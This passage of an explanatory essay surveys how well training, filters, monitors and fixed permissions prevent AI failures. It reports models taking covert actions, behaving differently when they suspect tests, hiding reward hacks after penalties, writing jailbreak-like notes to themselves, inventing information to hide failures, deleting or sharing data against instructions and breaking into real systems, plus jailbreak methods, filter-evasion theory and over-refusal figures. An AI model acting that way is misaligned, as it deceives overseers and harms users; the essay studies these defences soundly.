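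Training can still reduce failures that never came up during training, because a model doesn't store a separate probability for every text. A model that learns to refuse one request for a poison recipe will usually refuse similar requests too. It is less clear how far this carries over to dissimilar ones. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which it didn't carry over far enough to remove a backdoor the researchers had built into a model, even when they combined RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training. If the backdoor's trigger never appears in the training prompts, the model may learn to behave well only when the trigger is absent.

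Angell and colleagues found that openly harmful behaviour remained after safety training in the five small models they tested. With one try per question, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of questions, depending on the model. With 10,000 tries per question, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 17.9% and 99.5% of questions.

The models differed widely. The best, Olmo-3-7B, gave no harmful answer to about 82% of the questions, even after 10,000 attempts at each. By the rule of three, its failure rate on any one of those questions is probably below 3 in 10,000. Llama-3.2-1B eventually gave a harmful answer to almost every question. Better models and training can evidently make harmful answers much rarer, at least when the request is so plainly harmful that any rater would recognise it.

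### How an attacker can bring back a rare behaviour

A behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary conversations may still be easy to provoke. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about when this is possible. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

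The weight $\alpha$ is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Safety training can make $\alpha$ very small, but not zero in this model.

A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose an attacker writes sentences that are typical of the bad component, and let $d$ be the average of $\ln(P_-/P_+)$ for each of them. After $n$ such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are roughly

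$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{dn}$$

These odds pass one to one when $n$ is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/d$. The theorem makes this exact. There is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of $\gamma$, and its length in sentences is

$$n = \frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

With $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ and $d = 5$, the odds become even after about 3.2 sentences. If further training reduces $\alpha$ a hundredfold, to $10^{-9}$, the attacker needs about 4.1 sentences. A very large reduction in the rate of a behaviour may therefore give very little protection against someone trying to provoke it.

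Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common precautions. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one forces the attacker to write only $(\ln n)/d$ more sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers when $d = 5$. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. An attacker who spreads the attack over a conversation also needs more text in total, because each refusal is further evidence for the good component.

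They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained with RLHF. Since nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and prompted the original model with sentences from this copy. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the formula. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

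In the same experiment, the estimated $d$ was about five times larger in the model after RLHF than before it. RLHF may have made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and the experiment tested only two behaviours in one family of models, which is not enough to settle it.

The theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one over a long stretch of sentences. This is a much stronger condition than a nonzero probability of bad text. A malicious persona might come close to meeting it. An agent that confuses a test database with a live one probably doesn't, because its mistake is a slip within otherwise good behaviour rather than a character that the user can bring out by imitating it.

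Training can also change how a model responds to the text an attacker would use. If a model reliably refuses after several sentences of malicious text, the supposed bad component no longer behaves badly after those sentences, and the theorem does not apply. Only experiments can show whether training has achieved this for a given model. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not a system that limits the length of prompts or blocks outputs with a separate filter.

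The experiments are old too, and they tested attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are far from catastrophic. For current models, the theorem is best read as explaining why jailbreaks that invoke a persona can work, and as a reason not to infer security from a low average failure rate. It doesn't prove that every trained model can be jailbroken with a short prompt. But Dung and Mai report that models remain vulnerable to some jailbreaks despite very large efforts to train them to resist, so no developer seems to have solved the problem by training alone.

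### How far the measured rates have fallen

The best evidence in favour of this kind of training comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or deliberately does badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a specification that forbids such actions, and tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks.

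| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold. The study compared each model with itself before and after one kind of training, rather than comparing one year's model with the next, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The tests differed from the training tasks, so the models had not just memorised the right behaviour. In another experiment, the training largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into it.

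This is strong evidence that feedback training can reduce serious misbehaviour. Not all covert actions are catastrophic, but an agent that hides what it is doing is more dangerous than one that makes an arithmetic mistake. However, the training didn't eliminate covert actions. The remaining rate of 0.4% is one in 250, and some of those cases were serious. Further attempts to provoke the model with a hidden goal still made it misbehave.

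Results for commercial models are similar. According to the blogger thezvi's account of Google's safety tests in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model invents facts less than a third as often as its predecessor. It also resists attempts to hijack it through text in documents or web pages better than earlier models, and is less likely to persist with tasks it can't do. thezvi complains that Google sometimes chose a different older model for different comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead, but the drop in invented facts is still large.

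It is harder to say how much of such an improvement is due to feedback. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties appeared to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, rather than from later reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warned against applying the finding to other families of models. Someone comparing two finished models could therefore credit feedback with gains that came from better example answers.

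### When a model suspects a test

More seriously, Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that some of the thirtyfold drop came from models recognising the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning how far they act as their developers intend. The researchers found evidence that this suspicion itself changed behaviour, with models taking covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't.

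*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test far more often during one test than in real use. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of the test's runs, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures leave out any suspicions the models did not write down.

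Suppose a trained model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its rate of misbehaviour in testing would be 0.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real sessions, its rate in real use would be 1.8%, four and a half times higher. This would still be a large improvement on 13%, but no one could rely on the 0.4% figure when deciding whether to give the model access to a hospital's records.

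The bias also becomes a bigger problem as failure rates fall. If a model misbehaves in 13% of tests, testers have many examples to study. But at 0.01%, all the failures they see could come from a few tests that the model mistook for real use, and testers would learn little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test at all.

### When raters reward the wrong thing

Feedback can also introduce failures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

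One of the changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward partly encouraged sycophancy. Under the formula, if a flattering answer gets a reward $\beta$ higher than an honest one, training multiplies its probability relative to the honest one by about 2.7, however bad its advice is.

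OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from the tests and the trial, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The update then reached ChatGPT's users all at once. Most of the flattery was harmless, but the same tendency can severely harm someone in a mental health crisis who asks a model to confirm a dangerous belief.

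Rewarding refusals instead of agreement would not solve this. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a model that refuses every question about suicide could score very well on a test of refusals while failing people who need help. A rater therefore has to judge how an answer would affect the person who receives it, which is far harder than spotting a forbidden topic.

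A model's written reasoning can also mislead raters about how it reached its answer. Exame describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a hint. The models often left the hint out of their written reasoning and made up a justification for the answer. A reward model that scored this reasoning on how convincing it was would make such justifications more common.

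Penalising a model for reasoning about misbehaviour can make the misbehaviour harder to detect. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by a shortcut, such as altering the tests that check its code. Reasoning models often state these plans openly, so developers can use another model to look for them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising such thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intentions.

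Google later found the same thing in a small training run of its own that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

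A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, and the total rose by 26%. At the end there would be 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent. The number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, even though most hacks were still visible in the reasoning.

When the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a larger model, but OpenAI had independently reached the same conclusion, and both companies now advise against training models on their reasoning. Google also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to thezvi.

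To keep the reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour, developers who follow this policy give up one of the most direct ways of training the model not to misbehave. They can still penalise a hack when they detect it, but a hack that escapes detection earns a high reward, so training makes it more likely.

### What developers found in their strongest models

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six kinds of misaligned behaviour it had observed in the previous six months while training and testing models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) relays the details from CNN. In one rare case, an unreleased research model added instructions resembling a jailbreak to the summaries it kept for itself during long tasks, including a statement that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". Some instances of a model named 5.6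 Sol wrote themselves instructions to hide failures from the user by inventing information. Other agents shared files publicly despite instructions to use only local ones.

Like the Replit deletion, these incidents don't give a failure rate. They also involved internal models, some still in training, so feedback might have removed the behaviour later. But this training is meant to prevent such behaviour, and the summaries show how one bad output can persist, because once a model writes an instruction into its own notes, every later step of the task starts from text that contains it. OpenAI said in the same month that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

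OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The newer model was worse on some of the behaviours that matter most, despite what OpenAI had learned from training its predecessors. The decision also shows that tests can catch such a model before release if the problem is common enough to appear in them.

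Monitoring may become harder. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, an earlier Astra model's reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's. If this continues, developers will find fewer bad examples to learn from, and the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall even if the actual rate does not.

Some severe actions would be hard to correct with feedback even if the developers could see everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Their task was to attack a simulated target, so a rater who knew only what the models had been told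 might have approved the action that did the harm.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training runs. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring evidence that such break-ins are rare, but four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. The result also depends on Claude recognising another Claude model's misbehaviour.

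Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged in August 2026 that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It based this partly on tests of the models' alignment and partly on measures that would limit the damage. It notes, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Both would make a trained model look safer in tests than it is.

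METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

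Jurkovic and colleagues ran no tests of their own and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. Their reason for accepting the low rating also weakens with each more capable model, unless training or other safeguards improve at least as fast.

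## How much do filters on inputs and outputs stop?

Training can make a harmful output rarer, but the trained model can still produce it. A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks some of its inputs or outputs. Filters could therefore stop some harmful outputs from ever reaching the user, provided they detect every instance.

### From word lists to probes

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It takes little compute and is predictable. It works well for text with a fixed form, such as credit card numbers, but badly when the harm depends on what the text means. For example, a rule against the name of a poison blocks a nurse who uses that name to ask about the antidote, and it misses text that describes the poison without naming it.

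Developers train a separate model, called a classifier filter, to judge the meaning of text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started from a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted kinds include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry. An LLM wrote questions and answers of both kinds, and the researchers added variety by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies.

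The reply classifier gives a new score after every token, predicting whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as a score passes a threshold. It has to act early, because it can't take back text that the user has already read.

Classifiers that check prompts and replies separately can miss harm that depends on both. "Yes, double the amount" is harmless after a question about pancakes but may not be after one about explosives. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers could exploit this weakness, so they replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt.

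A probe is much cheaper than any of these. While an LLM works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe turns them into a score with a single weighted sum:

$$z = w\cdot a + b, \qquad \text{estimated probability of harm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They average $z$ over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause a harmless reply to be blocked.

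The probe also tends to make different mistakes from separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, its scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

### One message in a two-stage system

Anthropic's final design uses a probe first and a classifier second. If a student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 how to store a strong acid, for example, the probe scores the model's activations as it writes its reply. If the score stays below a threshold, as it does for about 94.5% of traffic, the classifier doesn't run.

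If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Say the probe gives the student's exchange a score of 2, because the reply mentions a dangerous chemical, and the classifier gives it −4, because the advice is about safety. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. If the system blocks anything above zero, the student gets the answer. If the classifier had given a score of 1, the final score would have been 1.55 and the system would have blocked the answer.

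Out of a million exchanges, the probe passes about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system refuses about 500. The probe can raise many false alarms because it only sends exchanges on for a closer check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assesses whether the reply falls into a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it.

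### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team its first version, which means trying to make it fail. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

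That version refused too many harmless requests for general use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective one, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing to run. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the earlier version and the 0.38% was measured on the later one, so quoting them together makes the filter look better than either test showed.

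Still, the filter cut the share of attempts that got through from 86% to less than 5%, at least a 17-fold reduction. The comparison used the same kind of attack with and without the filter, and the content could have contributed to a catastrophe. Filters therefore seem useful against this kind of harm.

In their 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair of classifiers and compared it with three newer designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

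| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

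Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got the system to answer all eight questions, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But participants in the programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers, while experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final system may therefore partly reflect who was trying to break it.

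The final system's lead over the others also rests on very few cases. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Anthropic also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between rounds. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but the counts are too small to rank them.

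The refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05% in December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic. The new design accounts for only a small part of this fall, since the old pair of classifiers, once rebuilt, refused only 0.073%. Its saving in computing power is much clearer, as the final system uses less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

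Filters can also make successful attacks less severe. To get past a filter, attackers often have to make the model work in an awkward way, which reduces the quality of its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Dangerous instructions with many errors may not work. But the researchers warn that the large difference between the two methods suggests attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

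### Most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose a million exchanges include 10 harmful ones, and a filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges and detects 95% of the harmful ones. It flags 500 exchanges, and the share of those flags that are right is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{500} = 1.9\%$$

If 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, and a filter flags about 500 per million and misses about one harmful exchange in twenty, then 9 or 10 of those flags would be correct and about 490 would be false alarms. At a billion exchanges a day, about 500 harmful ones would pass and about 490,000 harmless ones would be flagged. This is only an illustration, because the flag rate comes from Anthropic's 2026 system, the detection rate comes from the 2025 one, and the number of harmful exchanges is invented.

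Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful exchanges but raise more false alarms. Signs of this trade-off appear in tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran on two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

A false alarm can itself do harm if it stops urgent work. Security teams sometimes write a small exploit to check whether a flaw in their software is real. OpenAI's Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards, compared with 92% under the access the company gives vetted defenders. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

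Developers can reduce harmful replies further by combining a filter with a model that refuses well. Without filters, Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biological jailbreaks. If a filter caught 95% of the rest, regardless of how they had fooled the model, only about one attempt in 740 would succeed. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same inputs. But attackers look for inputs on which both fail, so multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often attacks succeed.

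The one-in-twenty figure has a similar weakness. If every new wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of success. But real attempts aren't independent, because a filter may block every version of one request and miss every request that uses a particular method. Repeated attempts can also get an attacker caught, since OpenAI reviews accounts that set off its monitors and may restrict or ban them.

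### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to defeat a system's safeguards. Its results cover trained refusals and filters together. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

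The protection is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences.

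Results from 2026 show that determined experts can still get past filters. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human red-teamers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours. The Decoder reported that the institute's testers later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

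OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's findings by Penligent, a site about security testing. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

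*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026), an outside comparison of four models, was more favourable to the best-defended ones. It estimated the cost of making each model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's results on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then and a fixed set of tests can miss attacks that skilled people find.

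Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to get past OpenAI's policies without making the model much less capable. OpenAI still thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

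Needing several hours of expert work or thousands of dollars to get past a filter will deter many people but not a well-funded group. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and others can use it with little effort or expense until the developer fixes it. Filters therefore reduce how often attacks succeed much more than they limit the worst output a successful attacker can obtain.

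Filters also protect only models that the developer runs. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off a separate filter and cheaply remove the trained refusals. The institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. So a strong filter on a closed model may only delay the misuse of a new ability, though the delay gives others time to prepare.

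### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Better filters may not remove this problem entirely. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some possible models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. A well-known version takes a number $r$, squares it $t$ times, and asks for the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes:

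$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

If $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, someone who doesn't know the prime factors of $n$ has to square ten times in a row. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a theorem of Euler's to replace the exponent, $2^{10} = 1024$, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. With very large primes and a very large $t$, this shortcut is still quick, but repeated squaring takes as long as the setter chooses.

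The result assumes that, without knowing the primes, nobody can solve such puzzles much faster, even by dividing the work among many computers. Cryptographers generally believe this but haven't proved it. A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, though other versions may be secure against one.

In the proof, a harmful request is encrypted, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. The wording of an innocent-looking prompt encodes both the encrypted request and the puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it, but a filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

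Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no filtering method of this kind works for every possible model, but not that filtering fails for any model in use. The model in their proof looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, which no developer would intend. They acknowledge that it is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked equally artificial, such as one that cost users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum more than $60 million in 2016. The problem can also arise more simply in practice, when a model understands a language or code that its weaker monitor does not. The UK institute notes that this can make a more capable model easier to attack.

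Filters could avoid the theorem's limit in two main ways. A filter could be as powerful as the model, but it would take a lot of compute and its developers would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. A filter could also use the model's internals, which the proof doesn't cover. Anthropic's probe does this with little compute. Once a model has decoded a hidden request, its activations may show signs of that request, though a probe would still have to recognise them.

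Checking the reply instead of the prompt helps when the harm is visible in the reply. But Ball and colleagues proved in a second theorem that some outputs can have harmful consequences that no efficient filter can detect, even one with more computing power than the model. This construction is also artificial, because a puzzle determines which outputs are harmful. However, the researchers give a realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise, in which a complex business plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain customers.

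### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Many accidents look more like the business plan than the weapon recipe. Anthropic's classifiers target content about weapons, and their constitution gives lists of common medications as an example of permitted content. A reply that gives ten times the right dose of a common medicine would look much like a correct one. To stop it, a filter would have to know the right dose for that patient, which requires a model that checks answers for correctness rather than for forbidden content.

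How much a filter reduces severe failures overall depends on how many of them involve the subjects it covers. Suppose there are 1,000 severe failures and 200 involve those subjects. If the filter catches 95% of the 200, 810 failures remain, and a perfect filter would still leave 800. So even a 17-fold reduction in successful attacks on one subject may change the total very little. The reduction is still valuable if the covered failures are the ones that could kill the most people.

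Mistaken actions are even harder to recognise from their content, because the same delete command can be routine or disastrous depending on the context. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra examines an agent's reasoning and actions together with the conversation, looks for signs such as destructive changes that the user didn't request, and can pause or end the task. In the Replit case, the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, so a monitor like this would have had good evidence that the deletion was unauthorised. It would have had much less evidence if the user had asked for a cleanup and the agent had misunderstood which files to remove.

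The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred. In some uses of OpenAI's programming interface, it can only send an alert, because it can't connect separate requests or pause the conversation. An alert that arrives seconds after a deletion can help someone start the recovery, but it can't prevent the loss.

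How often such monitors fail is hard to measure. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study in which the testers' choice of attacks could make the results of monitor evaluations misleading. Monitors may also miss accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake may show no sign in its reasoning that anything is wrong. Requiring a person's approval before any deletion would avoid the delay, but it does this by limiting the agent's permissions, without judging whether a particular deletion is harmful.

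## Can fixed rules and checks outside the model prevent the damage?

The Hackaday comment also lists outside checks among the remedies that have failed. Learned filters and monitors can fail because they have to judge whether something is harmful, but many checks don't have to. If a database account has no permission to delete records, the database rejects every delete command from that account, whether the agent sent it because of an unlucky draw, a recurring fault or an attacker's prompt. The agent may try to delete records as often as before, but its probability of success is zero for every input.

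Fixed rules are therefore the best candidates for refuting the no-guarantee reading, on which no remedy ever rules a catastrophic failure out.

### What common restrictions rule out

| Mechanism | What it makes impossible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent changes or deletes the protected data | It leaks the data, or gives bad advice based on it |
| Spending limit | The agent spends more than the limit | It wastes everything up to the limit |
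| Sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) | The agent reaches files or networks outside | It writes harmful code that someone later runs elsewhere |
| Required human approval | A listed action runs without a person's consent | The person approves a harmful action |
| Backup beyond the agent's reach | The agent permanently destroys the saved data | Newer data is lost, or the service is down for hours |
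| Schema validator (a program that checks an output's format) | A badly formatted output reaches the next program | A well-formatted output contains a wrong value |
| Proof checker | An invalid proof passes | The proof is valid, but for the wrong statement |

These guarantees hold only if the mechanism works, someone has set it up correctly, and software that the agent can't change enforces the rule. An instruction in a prompt is only more text for the model to process, which is why the code freeze in the Replit case did not protect the database.

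Small differences between rules can greatly change how much damage they prevent. An account that can't delete records may still be able to overwrite them all with blanks, so a ban on deletion protects less than read-only access. A limit of $100 per purchase lets an agent spend $100,000 in a day by making 1,000 purchases. A limit of $100 a day prevents that, but 50 copies of the agent with separate limits could still spend $5,000 a day.

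Human approval prevents only the harm that the reviewer notices. If one deletion request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of those, one request in 10,000 still does harm. The real rate may be higher, because a reviewer who has just approved 900 harmless requests may no longer read them closely. The approval screen should also show the exact command, since the agent's description of it may be wrong. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, told PBS, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that safety increasingly depends on which powers agents have and which of their actions need approval.

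A schema validator normally checks an output after the model has written it. Constrained decoding applies the same kind of rule while the model is writing. At each step, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a correctly formatted output, removes all the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

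Because the removed tokens have zero probability, the model cannot produce a badly formatted output. This guarantee covers only the format. If a prescription system requires a dose between 1 and 100 milligrams, both 5 and 50 pass, even if 50 would kill the patient. Lowering the maximum to 10 would block that mistake, but it would also block the right dose for anyone who needs 20.

### Checking a plan before a robot acts on it

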